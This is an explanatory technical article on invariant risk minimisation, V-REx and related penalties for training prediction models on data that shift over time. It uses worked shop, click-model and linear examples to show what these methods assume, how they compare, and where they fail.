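# Invariant risk minimisation and related penalties on data that change over time

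## What does it mean for data to shift over time, and how are models trained on them?

Invariant risk minimisation (IRM) is a method for training predictive models on data from several different sets of conditions. It adds a penalty to ordinary training, and the penalty grows when the model behaves differently from one set of conditions to the next. V-REx is a similar method with a simpler formula. Some researchers have applied such penalties to data that change over time, treating past hours, days or years as the conditions, in the hope that the model will keep lasting patterns and drop temporary ones. To help readers judge whether this works, this section explains what ordinary training assumes, how data change, and how companies with fast-changing data train their models.

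### Ordinary training and its assumption

Take an online shop that wants to predict purchases. Each time a visitor sees a product, the shop records a list of features $x$ (the product's category and price, the visitor's past purchases, the units sold this week) and a label $y$, which is 1 if the visitor buys and 0 otherwise. A model $f$ turns $x$ into a predicted probability of purchase, and a loss function $\ell(f(x), y)$ measures how far off the prediction was. Empirical risk minimisation (ERM), the formal name for ordinary training, picks the model with the lowest average loss on the $n$ recorded examples:

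$$\hat f = \arg\min_f \; \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \ell\big(f(x_i), y_i\big)$$

Anil, Gadanho and colleagues (2022) report in *On the Factory Floor* that Google's model for predicting clicks on search advertisements uses a sum of this kind as its basic objective, with some further terms added.

The shop wants a low expected loss on future visits. The law of large numbers connects this to the average loss on recorded visits, provided that past and future examples are all drawn independently from one fixed distribution $P(X, Y)$. This is the "i.i.d." (independent and identically distributed) assumption. The formula does not include time, so scrambling the dates in the shop's records would not change the minimum. If the distribution changes from one period to the next, a low training loss does not guarantee a low loss in the next period.

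### What can change

A temporal shift is a change over time in the joint distribution of inputs and labels. It helps to split that distribution into two factors:

$$P_t(X, Y) = P_t(X)\,P_t(Y \mid X)$$

Suppose the shop sells cosmetics and furniture. In an ordinary week before a sale begins, 30% of product views are of cosmetics, and 4% of those end in a purchase. The other 70% are of furniture, and 1% of those end in a purchase. Overall, 1.9% of views end in a purchase.

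If the sale only draws more people to the cosmetics pages, raising those pages' share of views to 60%, the overall rate rises to 2.8%. This is covariate shift, because $P(X)$ has changed and $P(Y \mid X)$ has not. A model that had learned both rates correctly still predicts the correct rate for each product.

If instead the mix of views stays the same and discounts triple both purchase rates, the overall rate becomes 5.7%. The same visitor looking at the same product is then three times as likely to buy, and a model with the old rates predicts only a third of the purchases that occur. *Drift Happens* (Holzinger and Colletti, 2026) calls a change in $P(Y \mid X)$ concept drift, but *Characterizing Concept Drift* (Webb, Hyde and colleagues, 2015) uses the same term for any change in the joint distribution.

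Label shift is a change in $P(Y)$, the overall frequency of purchases. It happened in both versions of the sale, and Webb and colleagues point out that $P(Y)$ cannot change unless $P(X)$ or $P(Y \mid X)$ does. Some authors reserve the term for cases where $P(X \mid Y)$ stays fixed, meaning that buyers look the same as before but there are more of them.

Real sales promotions combine all of these shifts. *Capturing Conversion Rate Fluctuation during Sales Promotions* (Chan, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) describes how this happens on Alibaba's shopping platform Taobao. The share of clicks that lead to a purchase falls before a sale, as customers hold back, then rises sharply during it and recovers afterwards. The mix of products on display also changes, with cosmetics and household goods among the categories most affected. During Taobao's June sale, the production model's AUC, a measure of ranking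 quality, fell by as much as 10%, and its predicted purchase rate was about a third of the actual rate. Taobao held 33 sales in 2022, which took up about half the year.

### Gradual, recurring and abrupt change

Shifts differ in pace as well as kind. *When to Retrain* (2026), a study of retraining policies, simulates three patterns and gives an example of each. In abrupt drift, the relation between input and label changes in one step, as when fraudsters switch tactics overnight. In gradual drift, a new relation gradually replaces the old one, as when users' tastes change over weeks. In recurring drift, the relation alternates between states, such as weekdays and weekends.

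Webb and colleagues propose two measurements that distinguish a lasting change from a fluctuation. The magnitude of a drift is the distance between the distributions at its start and its end. Its path length is the total distance the distribution moves between those two points. The magnitude may be close to zero between an ordinary week before the shop's sale and an ordinary week after it, even though the path is long. A slow, steady change in taste can have the same path length but a large magnitude.

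The value of old data depends on the kind of drift. After a permanent break, old data are misleading. Under gradual drift, they become less relevant with age, as Anil and colleagues report for advertising data. Under recurring drift, data from an old sale may predict the next sale better than yesterday's data. Chan and colleagues compared Taobao's sales of 8 August and 9 September and found that one combination of user group and product category made up 0.38% of purchases in the first and 0.36% in the second. Another combination's share changed proportionally more, from 0.047% to 0.058%, but the match was close enough for them to build a method on retrieving data from similar past sales.

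### Spurious correlations and environments

*ELBO_TDS* (Zhu, Fu and colleagues, 2025), a paper on recommender systems, divides the causes behind data that shift over time into stable and time-varying factors. Stable factors, such as a customer's lasting preferences or an item's category, persist from one period to the next. Time-varying factors include promotions, trends and changes in what the site displays. Both kinds affect the features and the label, so a model can learn a link between a feature and the label that exists only because of a temporary cause. The literature on invariance calls such a link a spurious correlation.

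In the shop, discounted products sell in large numbers, so the feature "units sold this week" rises along with the probability of purchase. ERM will use that feature because it lowers the average loss. The day after the sale, the weekly count is still high but the discount has gone, so the model predicts purchases that don't happen. The discount caused people to buy, and the sales count was only a proxy for it. The proxy was useful during the sale, though, and a model that ignored it would probably have done worse on those days.

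If the shop pools all its data, it cannot see the problem. If it separates sale days from ordinary days, it can check whether the sales count predicts purchases equally well in both. Each such subset of the training data, treated as having a distribution of its own, is an environment. Write $R_e(f)$ for the average loss of model $f$ in environment $e$, which holds $n_e$ of the $n$ examples. The quantity that ERM minimises is then just a weighted average:

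$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \ell\big(f(x_i), y_i\big) = \sum_e \frac{n_e}{n}\, R_e(f)$$

If two environments are the same size, a model with losses of 0.2 and 0.4 has the same average loss as a model with a loss of 0.3 in both. A penalty on the variance of the loss across environments, as in V-REx, favours the second model.

Data from several hospitals have natural boundaries between environments, but a stream of clicks has to be divided into time windows. Zhu and colleagues count the choice of window among the obstacles to using invariance methods in recommendation. If a shop treats each week as an environment and runs a two-day sale, any week with sale days in it also contains ordinary days, so the environment mixes the conditions that the method is meant to compare.

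### Offline and incremental training

Offline training uses a fixed history and usually goes over it many times. One use of a training example is called a pass, and a full pass over the dataset is an epoch. Holzinger and Colletti train offline on school portraits from 1905 to 2013, product reviews and abstracts of scientific papers. For each cut-off date, they fit a model for a fixed number of epochs on all data up to that date. All past periods are available at once, so comparing environments requires no extra data handling.

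Incremental training starts from the model already in service. In the routine that Wang (2023), in *Methodologies for Improving Modern Industrial Recommender Systems*, describes, the system turns the past 24 hours of user activity into training examples at midnight. It then loads the previous day's checkpoint (the saved state of the model) and trains on the new examples for one epoch. If $C_t$ is the checkpoint after period $t$ and $\mathcal{B}_{t+1}$ the next batch of data, the whole procedure is

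$$C_{t+1} = \mathcal{U}(C_t;\, \mathcal{B}_{t+1})$$

where $\mathcal{U}$ is the update. Last month's examples affect today's model only through what they left behind in the checkpoint. Google's advertising model likewise makes a single pass through its logs in chronological order. *An Industrial-Scale Sequential Recommender for LinkedIn Feed Ranking* (2026) describes a slight variation: each update feeds in a member's full history as input but computes the loss only on new interactions.

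Large recommendation systems work like this partly because they have so much data. *Inherit4Rec* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports about 50 billion examples a day in its experimental data from the video platform Kuaishou. When an existing model was enlarged, continuing from its checkpoint took seven daily windows of data, while training the larger model from scratch took 25. *An Incremental Learning framework for Large-scale CTR Prediction* (Katsileros, Mandilaras and colleagues, 2022) reports that at the advertising company Taboola, training from scratch on 14 days of data took about two and a half hours, while an update on fresh data took about 12 minutes. The company trains more than 100 such models daily.

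Models need to be updated quickly because their predictions get worse as the data change. Wang, Lu and colleagues (2023), in *Streaming CTR Prediction*, trained several click-prediction models on a public mobile advertising dataset and then stopped updating them. The models' average AUC declined over the following hours. Models also predict poorly for new products, because each product starts with default parameters and the model must first train on some responses to it.

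There is also evidence that a second pass over the data can do harm. In *Towards Understanding the Overfitting Phenomenon of Deep Click-Through Rate Prediction Models*, Zhang, Sheng and colleagues at Alibaba (2022) saw test performance drop sharply as the second epoch began. They suggest this may be why most industrial click models train on their data only once.

Models trained incrementally can forget what they learned from older data. Taboola's models did worse after an update on fresh data alone than models trained on the full fortnight. The engineers got a gain only once they also trained each updated model to match the predictions of a "teacher" model trained on the longer history. A more direct remedy is replay, or training again on data from earlier periods. *GenPage* (2026) describes Netflix's system for building homepages, which continues training each day from the previous day's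 checkpoint on a mixture of the newest data and a sample of older data. Wang and colleagues also found that replaying stored examples improved their click models.

An invariance penalty that compares today's data with last week's needs examples from both, so a system trained incrementally must replay last week's examples by training on them again.

### Measuring performance on the next period

Click and purchase models mostly serve to rank products, so researchers usually score them by AUC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It equals the probability that the model gives a randomly chosen positive example a higher score than a randomly chosen negative one, with ties counting half. A value of 1 is a perfect ranking and 0.5 is what guessing achieves. Here are six product views from the shop:

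| Visitor | Product | Model's score | Bought? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | Lipstick | 0.8 | Yes |
| Ana | Lamp | 0.7 | No |
| Ana | Soap | 0.6 | Yes |
| Ben | Chair | 0.3 | No |
| Ben | Soap | 0.2 | Yes |
| Ben | Lamp | 0.1 | No |

Three purchases and three non-purchases make nine pairs. The model ranks the purchase higher in six of them, so the AUC is 6/9, or 0.67. Ana's own views form two of these pairs, and Ben's form another two. The model ranks one of the two correctly for each visitor. Its scores therefore reflect that Ana buys more readily than Ben, but they are no better than chance for choosing what to show either of them.

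Grouped AUC, or GAUC, exposes this. *Optimized Cost per Click in Taobao Display Advertising* (2017) introduced it after finding that AUC could be a poor guide to results in production. It computes AUC within each group $g$ and takes a weighted average:

$$\mathrm{GAUC} = \frac{\sum_g w_g\,\mathrm{AUC}_g}{\sum_g w_g}$$

In the Taobao version, a group is one user at one advertising position, and its weight $w_g$ is the number of impressions or clicks. Groups with only positive or only negative examples are excluded because they contain no positive-negative pairs to compare. If each visitor is a group, the GAUC in the example is 0.5.

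AUC and GAUC depend only on the order of the scores. If a sale tripled every purchase probability and the model's predictions did not reflect the change at all, both measures could stay the same. That would be a serious error in an advertising system, which uses predicted probabilities to set prices.

Test data are usually a random part of the dataset, which puts training and test examples in the same periods and hides any shift between periods. In next-period evaluation, the model trains on data up to period $T$ and is tested on period $T+1$, as in deployment. For a model that updates continually, one can repeat the test at every step and average the results. Google's engineers do this example by example, recording each prediction before the model trains on the outcome.

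Wang and colleagues tested eight click models both ways, first on a random held-out sample from the first seven days of their data and then on next-hour tests over the last three. A plain neural network scored 0.789 on the random sample and 0.769 on the next-hour tests, but the two scores come from different days, so the gap is not a clean measure of shift. The models' ranking also changed. xDeepFM rose from last on the random sample to fourth on the next-hour tests, while a factorisation machine, an older and simpler design, fell from joint fifth to last.

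## How do IRM, V-REx and their relatives work?

Invariance penalties developed from a statistical method for finding causes. The method assumes that a cause, like the shop's discount, keeps the same relation to the label when conditions change, while a proxy, like the weekly sales count, may not.

### Invariant causal prediction

Peters, Bühlmann and Meinshausen (2015), in *Causal inference using invariant prediction*, turned this idea into a procedure. They assume that some subset $S^*$ of the features determines the label by the same rule in every environment $e$:

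$$Y^e = g(X^e_{S^*}, \varepsilon^e)$$

Here $\varepsilon^e$ is random noise that is independent of the features in $S^*$ and has the same distribution in every environment. The features may change in any way between environments. If $S^*$ contains all the direct causes of the label, the assumption holds as long as nothing else that changes between environments acts on the label directly.

$S^*$ is unknown, so invariant causal prediction (ICP) tries every subset of features. In the faster of its two versions, it fits one regression per subset on the pooled data. It then tests whether the residuals, the gaps between actual and predicted labels, have the same mean and variance in each environment. It rejects the subsets that fail and outputs only the features that appear in every remaining subset. If the remaining subsets are {price, discount} and {price, category}, the output is {price}.

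In data from gene-knockout experiments, for example, the activity of one gene varied more after interventions on other genes than without them, so the empty subset failed. Once the regression included the activity of a second gene, the difference was no longer significant, so the subset containing that second gene passed.

If each of ICP's tests wrongly rejects a true hypothesis at most 5% of the time, $S^*$ passes with a probability of at least 95%. When $S^*$ passes, the output is guaranteed to contain only features from $S^*$. The output may well be empty, though. With a single environment it always should be, because even the empty subset passes when there are no other environments to compare.

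The search takes a lot of computation because 20 features have about a million subsets, and 30 have about a billion. ICP also needs features that could plausibly be causes, unlike single pixels in a photograph.

### IRM as a two-level problem

Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues (2019), in *Invariant Risk Minimization*, proposed learning the features instead of choosing among given ones. They split the model into a representation $\Phi$, which turns the raw input into features, and a classifier $w$, which turns those features into a prediction. IRM then looks for a representation on which one classifier is optimal in every training environment:

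$$\min_{\Phi,\,w} \sum_e R_e(w \circ \Phi) \quad \text{subject to} \quad w \in \arg\min_{\bar w} R_e(\bar w \circ \Phi) \text{ for every } e$$

The problem has two levels because each constraint contains its own minimisation. Checking a candidate $\Phi$ means finding the best classifiers on top of it in each environment and seeing whether all environments share one. For squared loss and cross-entropy (the usual loss for classification), this requires the expected label given the features to be the same in every environment.

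Arjovsky and colleagues illustrate the idea with two features, one a cause of the label and the other an effect of it:

$$X_1 = N_1, \qquad Y = X_1 + N_Y, \qquad X_2 = Y + N_2$$

The noise terms $N_1$ and $N_Y$ have variance $\sigma^2$, which is 10 in one environment and 20 in the other. $N_2$ always has variance 1. The best linear predictors of $Y$ have these coefficients:

| Features used | $\sigma^2 = 10$ | $\sigma^2 = 20$ |
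|---|---|---|
| $X_1$ | 1 | 1 |
| $X_2$ | 0.95 | 0.98 |
| $X_1$ and $X_2$ | 0.09 and 0.91 | 0.05 and 0.95 |

Only the regression on $X_1$ has the same coefficient in both environments, so IRM accepts it. ICP would reject it because its residual variance rises from 10 to 20.

In the training environments, IRM's choice to predict from $X_1$ gives squared errors of 10 and 20, whereas predicting from $X_2$ gives errors of about 1. This choice helps only if the relationship between $Y$ and $X_2$ later no longer holds. For example, if something fixed $X_2$ at a million, any predictor that used it would have a huge error.

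The constraints apply only to the training environments. Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski prove in *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization* that a predictor can come very close to satisfying them and still behave like an ERM model in other environments.

### From IRM to IRMv1

Solving a new minimisation problem in every environment at every step of training a neural network would take too much computation. Arjovsky and colleagues therefore replaced the constraints with a penalty that is quick to compute, which they call IRMv1.

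The derivation of IRM starts from the distance between $w$ and the best classifier in each environment. This distance is a poor penalty because it grows as the representation approaches the right answer, so gradient descent would move away from that answer. Suppose $\Phi$ passes on $X_1$ unchanged but multiplies $X_2$ by 0.01. When $\sigma^2 = 10$, the best classifier compensates with a weight of about 91 on the shrunken feature, far from the desired weight of 0. If $\Phi$ removes $X_2$ entirely, the distance drops to zero.

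For a linear classifier with squared loss, the gradient of the loss with respect to $w$ avoids this problem. It is zero exactly when $w$ is optimal, and it changes smoothly as $\Phi$ changes.

The gradient has a loophole, however. If training divides all the features by ten and multiplies the classifier's weights by ten, the predictions stay the same but the squared gradient falls a hundredfold. Arjovsky and colleagues close the loophole by fixing $w$, so that only $\Phi$ can change. For linear models they prove that a single fixed number, 1, is enough. $\Phi$ then becomes the whole model $f$, and the objective is

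$$\min_f \sum_e \Big[ R_e(f) + \lambda \,\big\| \nabla_{w}\, R_e(w \cdot f)\big|_{w=1} \big\|^2 \Big]$$

The penalty tests whether multiplying all the model's outputs by a number slightly above or below 1 would reduce the loss in environment $e$. If it would, the outputs are too small or too large for that environment. In a classifier, the number multiplies the logit, the score that the model converts into a probability.

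The IRMv1 penalty is a much weaker test than the original constraint. For squared loss, the gradient is zero whenever the average of $f^2$ equals the average of $f \cdot y$, so the penalty checks one number per environment, whereas IRM compares whole functions. Huh and Baidya (2022) also point out in *The Missing Invariance Principle Found* that IRMv1 imposes a separate condition on each environment and never compares environments directly.

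Later variants change different parts of this method. *What Is Missing in IRM Training and Evaluation?* (Zhang, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) compares seven methods, including IRMv0 and Fishr. IRMv0 trains $w$ along with the rest of the model, which reopens the loophole. Fishr penalises the variance of the loss gradients across environments.

### IRMv1 on a single feature

Suppose the label is $y = a v$, where the feature $v$ has mean 0 and variance 1, and $a$ is 1.0 in the first environment and 0.8 in the second. The model is $f = b v$. Multiplying its output by $w$ gives a squared loss of $(wb - a)^2$, and the derivative at $w = 1$ is

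$$2b(b - a)$$

ERM on equal amounts of data from both environments chooses $b = 0.9$. At that value, the derivative is −0.18 in the first environment, where the outputs are slightly too small, and +0.18 in the second, where they are slightly too large. ERM stops at 0.9 because the two derivatives cancel in the pooled data. IRMv1 squares them before adding, so the penalty is 0.0648.

At $b = 0$ both derivatives are zero, because multiplying an output of zero by any number still gives zero. The useless predictor therefore also counts as invariant. Arjovsky and colleagues note this and rely on the ordinary loss to rule it out, but whether it does depends on $\lambda$. In this example the best $b$ stays close to 0.9 until $\lambda$ reaches about 25, then jumps to about 0.01. No other value of $b$ makes both derivatives zero, because $v$ has no stable relation to the label. If the model had a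 second feature whose relation was stable, a large $\lambda$ would shift it towards that feature.

### Penalties on the losses

A simpler approach is to compare the losses themselves. Suppose predictor A has losses of 0.20, 0.30 and 0.40 in three environments, and predictor B has losses of 0.33, 0.34 and 0.35. If the environments are of equal size, ERM selects A, because its mean loss is 0.30 and B's is 0.34.

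Krueger and colleagues (2020), in *Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation*, introduced V-REx, which adds a multiple of the variance of the losses. With $m$ environments and mean loss $\bar R(f)$, the objective is

$$\bar R(f) + \beta \cdot \frac{1}{m}\sum_e \big(R_e(f) - \bar R(f)\big)^2$$

A's variance is 0.00667 and B's is 0.00007. B therefore has the lower total once $\beta$ exceeds $0.04 / 0.0066$, or about 6.1. B is worse than A in two of the three environments and better in the third.

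The threshold depends on how the losses are combined and how the variance is computed. Krueger and colleagues add the variance to the sum of the losses instead of the mean, which raises the threshold from 6.1 to about 18. Code that divides by $m - 1$ when computing the variance lowers it from 6.1 to about 4.0. A value of $\beta$ copied from one implementation may therefore give a stronger or weaker penalty in another.

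The gradient of the objective shows what the penalty does during training:

$$\frac{1}{m}\sum_e \Big[1 + 2\beta\big(R_e(f) - \bar R(f)\big)\Big] \nabla R_e(f)$$

V-REx gives more weight to environments with above-average losses and less to the others. For predictor A with $\beta = 10$, the factors in square brackets are −1, 1 and 3. The negative factor makes the update push the loss up in the environment where the model does best. Krueger and colleagues acknowledge that this is counter-intuitive but argue that it can be necessary for good performance under larger shifts.

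Their argument rests on MM-REx, or minimax risk extrapolation, from which they derived V-REx. MM-REx minimises the worst weighted combination of the losses, where the weights $q_e$ sum to 1 but may be negative, down to a limit $q_{\min}$:

$$\max_{q} \sum_e q_e R_e(f) \;=\; \bar R(f) + (1 - m\,q_{\min})\Big(\max_e R_e(f) - \bar R(f)\Big)$$

Negative weights represent a shift that continues beyond the range of the training data. Suppose a shop's model has a loss of 0.5 on cosmetics and 0.2 on furniture. Cosmetics make up 30% of views on ordinary days and 60% during a sale, so the model's losses in these two environments are 0.29 and 0.38. Weights of −1 and 2 on these losses give 0.47, which is the loss the model would have if cosmetics made up 90% of views. A model with equal losses in the two environments would have the same loss however far the mix moved in this direction. Weights of −2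 and 3 correspond to a cosmetics share of 120%, so MM-REx guards against some shifts that cannot occur.

Xie, Ye and colleagues (2020), in *Risk Variance Penalization*, proposed RVP, which replaces the variance with the standard deviation:

$$\bar R(f) + \gamma \sqrt{\frac{1}{m}\sum_e \big(R_e(f) - \bar R(f)\big)^2}$$

B now beats A once $\gamma$ exceeds 0.54. If all the losses were ten times smaller, this threshold would stay the same, whereas the V-REx threshold would rise from 6.1 to 61. As the gaps between the losses close, the gradient of the variance also shrinks, while the gradient of the standard deviation does not shrink until the gaps disappear. Xie and colleagues show that, for a given model and dataset, some value of $\gamma$ makes RVP equal to MM-REx. That value depends on how the losses are spread, so it can change during training.

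### Equal losses and equal classifiers

Researchers working on recommender systems sometimes use V-REx as a practical substitute for IRM. In *RMBRec*, Cai, Cheng and colleagues (2026) treat product views, cart additions and purchases as separate environments. They penalise the variance of the losses across these environments and call this an efficient approximation to IRM.

However, a predictor can meet either condition and fail the other. In the single-feature example, $b = 0.9$ gives a loss of 0.01 in both environments, so the V-REx penalty is zero, but the IRMv1 penalty is not. At $b = 0$, the losses are 1 and 0.64, so V-REx penalises this useless predictor, while the IRMv1 penalty is zero.

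The example with a cause and an effect produces a more serious conflict. The predictor $\hat Y = X_1$ has losses of 10 and 20 in the two environments, because the label is noisier in the second. The predictor $\hat Y = X_2$ has a loss of exactly 1 in both, so V-REx prefers the effect to the cause at any value of $\beta$. With IRMv1, the only linear predictors with no penalty are $X_1$ and zero, and $X_1$ has the lower loss. Krueger and colleagues derive the same result for V-REx in a more general linear model, and they recommend IRM where some environments are inherently noisier than others. They find V-REx stronger where the mix of inputs also changes.

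### GroupDRO and CORAL

GroupDRO, short for group distributionally robust optimisation, minimises $\max_e R_e(f)$, the loss in the worst environment. It is the same as MM-REx with no negative weights allowed. It doesn't require equal losses: a model with losses of 0.35, 0.10 and 0.10 scores the same as one with 0.35 everywhere. CORAL, short for correlation alignment, ignores the labels in its penalty and equalises the covariances of the features. If $C_e$ is the covariance matrix of a model's $d$ features in environment $e$, the penalty for a pair of environments is

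$$\frac{1}{4d^2}\,\big\| C_e - C_{e'} \big\|_F^2$$

where the double bars denote the sum of the squared entries.

Making features look alike across environments can be the wrong goal when the frequency of the labels changes. Arjovsky and colleagues consider two environments in which 50% and 90% of labels are positive. If the features have exactly the same distribution in both, the model must predict positives equally often in each. If it predicts positives half the time, at least 40% of its predictions in the second environment are wrong. (The paper gives the maximum accuracy as 20%, but the arithmetic gives 60%.) CORAL matches only covariances, so it makes this outcome more likely without forcing it.

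The loss-based objectives rate the two predictors as follows, with the lower score winning:

| Objective | Predictor A | Predictor B |
|---|---|---|
| ERM (mean loss) | 0.300 | 0.340 |
| GroupDRO | 0.400 | 0.350 |
| MM-REx, $q_{\min} = -1$ | 0.700 | 0.380 |
| V-REx, $\beta = 10$ | 0.367 | 0.341 |
| RVP, $\gamma = 1$ | 0.382 | 0.348 |

### One training step

In code, all these methods differ from ERM only in how they build the loss. The following step covers V-REx and IRMv1:

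```
for each environment e:
    draw two random batches, B1 and B2, from e
    loss[e] = average loss of f on B1 and B2 together

    # for IRMv1 only
    g1 = derivative of the average loss of w * f on B1, at w = 1
    g2 = derivative of the average loss of w * f on B2, at w = 1
    gradpen[e] = g1 * g2

if method is V-REx:  penalty = variance of loss[e] across environments
if method is IRMv1:  penalty = mean of gradpen[e] across environments

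weight = low value during warm-up, full value afterwards
total  = mean of loss[e] + weight * penalty
if weight > 1:  total = total / weight

change the parameters of f by one gradient step on total
```

Each training step needs data from every environment, so seven environments require seven sets of batches. IRMv1 also requires differentiating a gradient, but V-REx does not.

Squaring a noisy estimate gives a result that is too large on average, because errors in both directions become positive. IRMv1 therefore multiplies estimates from two independent batches. The product has the correct average, although it can be negative in a single step. V-REx has a similar problem, but its standard form does not correct for it. If individual losses have a standard deviation of 0.5 and each of three environments supplies 1,000 examples, sampling noise alone adds about 0.00017 to the expected variance,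 more than twice predictor B's true variance.

Early experiments largely avoided this noise by using the whole training set at each step. Zhang, Sharma and colleagues found that small batches raised the average accuracy of seven methods from 67.0% to 68.4% on a benchmark of coloured handwritten digits. They suggest that the randomness helps training escape poor solutions.

### Penalty weight and warm-up

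There is no standard penalty weight. Krueger and colleagues searched between 100 and 1,000,000 on the coloured digits, but between 0.0001 and 10 on a collection of photographs, where they chose 0.1. When the weight is large, dividing the total loss by it keeps the training steps from becoming enormous without changing which model is best. The code that Arjovsky and colleagues published has the same effect, because it multiplies the ordinary loss by 0.00001 and leaves the penalty unchanged.

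A finite weight also enforces the constraint only approximately. Enforcing it more closely requires raising the weight during training, but Huh and Baidya explain that this makes training unstable and slow to converge. They instead use an augmented Lagrangian, which adds a second term whose strength grows while the constraint is violated, so the penalty weight can stay moderate, at around 10.

The timing of the penalty matters as much as its weight. Krueger and colleagues got their best results on the digits by keeping the weight low for about 100 epochs and then raising it sharply. If the penalty is strong from the start, the model has not yet learned any useful features, and the easiest way to reduce the penalty is to predict the same thing for every input. If the penalty becomes strong too late, the network has already begun to memorise its training examples, so all the losses are close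 to zero and differ little from each other. In one of their runs, ERM alone eventually lowered both the V-REx and IRMv1 penalties in this way, without making the model invariant.

They suggest raising the weight when the gap between training and validation performance starts to grow. They based this rule on the digits alone and say that it needs testing on other tasks. The rule also assumes that the model passes over the same data repeatedly, but a click model that trains once on each day's examples does not.

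### The same parameters in every environment

Every loss in these formulas is computed with the same version of the model. Suppose last week's model had a loss of 0.30 on last week's data, and today's model has a loss of 0.34 on today's data. The difference could come from a change in the data or from updates to the model. To separate the two, the system must run last week's examples through today's model.

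Saving last week's loss would not be enough for training either. The V-REx update combines the gradients from all the environments, each calculated at the current parameters, and a saved number has no gradient. With only the saved 0.30, the penalty could pull today's loss towards 0.30 but could not adjust the model's behaviour on last week's data.

IRMv1 can produce a penalty from today's data alone because it treats each environment separately. But that penalty only measures whether rescaling the model's outputs would improve today's predictions, and ordinary training on today's data already makes any such improvement.

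## Why should what was stable in the past stay stable in the future?

The argument for using invariance over time assumes that some causes of a label keep the same relation to it from one period to the next, while others do not. If the changing relations differed across past periods, a predictor that works equally well in all of those periods should depend only on the stable relations, and it should keep working in the next period. Arjovsky and colleagues define a spurious correlation as one that nobody expects to hold in the future as it did in the past. However, comparing past periods can only show that a relation has been stable so far.

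### Stable and time-varying factors

Time-varying factors can be useful for prediction. In an example from Zhu and colleagues, few users buy overpriced luxury goods on an ordinary day, but heavy discounts raise sales on a promotion day. A model that used only the stable factors would make the same forecast on both days and be wrong on at least one.

A small linear example makes it possible to calculate what each method gains and loses:

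$$y = s + a\,v + \varepsilon$$

Here $y$ might be the amount a customer spends, $s$ the customer's lasting interest in the product and $v$ the product's weekly sales count. The features $s$ and $v$ are independent, with mean 0 and variance 1, and the noise $\varepsilon$ has the same variance in every period. The coefficient $a$ was 0.9, 0.7 and 0.5 in three past periods of equal size. A predictor $b s + c v$ then has the squared loss

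$$(1-b)^2 + (a-c)^2 + \mathrm{Var}(\varepsilon)$$

The first two terms are the excess loss, which a predictor with the right weights for that period would avoid.

ERM on the pooled data gives $s$ a weight of 1 and $v$ a weight of 0.7, the average of the three coefficients. Training on the last period alone gives weights of 1 and 0.5. For IRM, Arjovsky and colleagues prove that a linear predictor is invariant exactly when its IRMv1 derivative is zero in every environment, which here means

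$$2\big[b(b-1) + c(c-a)\big] = 0$$

for all three values of $a$. That is possible only if $c = 0$, and then $b$ is either 1 or 0. The ordinary loss rules out $b = 0$, so exact IRM predicts from $s$ and drops $v$.

### What the argument assumes

The past data have to contain enough variation. If $a$ had been 0.7 in all three periods, IRM would have kept $v$ at 0.7, and a later change in $a$ would have hurt IRM as much as ERM. *Invariant Causal Prediction for Sequential Data* (Pfister, Bühlmann and Peters, 2017) adapts ICP to time-ordered data and points out that the method returns the empty set in such a case, which is correct but uninformative. IRM instead returns the ERM predictor, with no sign that variation was missing.

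The stable relation also has to be strong enough to give useful predictions. If the coefficient of $s$ were 0.2 instead of 1, a predictor without $v$ would explain only 4% of the variance in $y$, while $v$ explained 25% even in the last period. If nothing about the label were stable, IRM could only predict a constant.

The two kinds of factor must also be separable. Suppose $s$ and $v$ have a correlation of 0.5. A regression on $s$ alone then has the coefficient $1 + 0.5a$, which changes with $a$, so it no longer satisfies IRM's constraint. The only useful linear predictor that does is $s - 0.5v$, the part of $s$ that is uncorrelated with $v$. This predictor gives $v$ a negative weight even though $a$ has never been negative. If $a$ becomes 0.3, its excess loss is 0.64.

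Finally, relations that were stable in the past have to stay stable. Lazzaretto, Peters and Pfister (2024), in *Invariant Subspace Decomposition*, state this assumption explicitly for linear models whose coefficients change over time. Any part of the coefficients that was constant in the past must stay constant at all future times, and the features it applies to must stay uncorrelated with the rest. If the coefficient of $s$ fell from 1 to 0.5 in the next period, the excess loss of each of the three predictors would rise by 0.25, and nobody could have predicted this by comparing past periods.

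Zhu and colleagues support a milder version of this assumption with production data. For most items, the coefficient of variation of the three-day average click rate (its standard deviation divided by its mean) stayed below 4, and short-term changes in the features added up to little over time. They therefore suppose that stable factors govern behaviour "within a manageable time window". This is weak evidence for a stable relation to the label, because a limit of 4 allows large variation and the relation can change while the feature distributions stay the same. In the linear example, $a$ falls by almost half although the distributions of $s$ and $v$ never change.

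### Cutting time into environments

The argument also needs time windows that separate different conditions. The simplest approach is to cut the data into disjoint blocks, such as weeks. *Invariance, Causality and Robustness* (2018) describes the search for good blocks as a kind of change-point problem, and adds that the choice of blocks must not depend on effects of the label. Calendar dates meet this condition. If the shop called a week a "sale period" whenever purchases were high, it would be sorting the data by outcome, and even a stable relation could look different between sale periods and other weeks.

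Pfister and colleagues lay a grid of possible change points over the data so that they don't have to choose a single set of blocks. They compare regression coefficients and noise variances between pairs of blocks and correct for the number of comparisons. For gradual shifts, they suggest fitting a smooth curve to the residuals over time.

*Wild-Time* (Yao, Choi and colleagues, 2022), a benchmark of datasets that shift over time, uses sliding windows instead. With $T$ periods and windows of length $L$, there are $T - L + 1$ overlapping environments, so seven periods and windows of three give five. The three middle periods each appear in three windows, but the newest period, often the most relevant, appears in only one.

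Overlap also makes the environments more alike. In the linear example, sliding windows of two periods have coefficients of 0.8 and 0.6, so the spread is half the original. The average IRMv1 penalty on the ERM predictor falls from 0.052 to 0.020, so the same penalty weight $\lambda$ does less to discourage reliance on $v$.

Windows that are too long can hide the change completely. If $a$ alternates between 0.9 and 0.5 from week to week, weekly environments reveal the change. But every fortnight has an average coefficient of 0.7, so exact IRM on fortnightly environments accepts $v$ with a weight of 0.7.

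Even windows of the right length can fail to show a change if they start at the wrong time. Pfister and colleagues describe a series in which the coefficient of the only feature is 1 for the first 100 observations and −1 for the next 100. Splitting the series after observation 100 gives two opposite slopes. But if the pattern kept repeating, blocks of 100 starting at observation 51 would each contain 50 observations from each regime, so their slopes would all be near 0 and the relation would look equally weak in every block.

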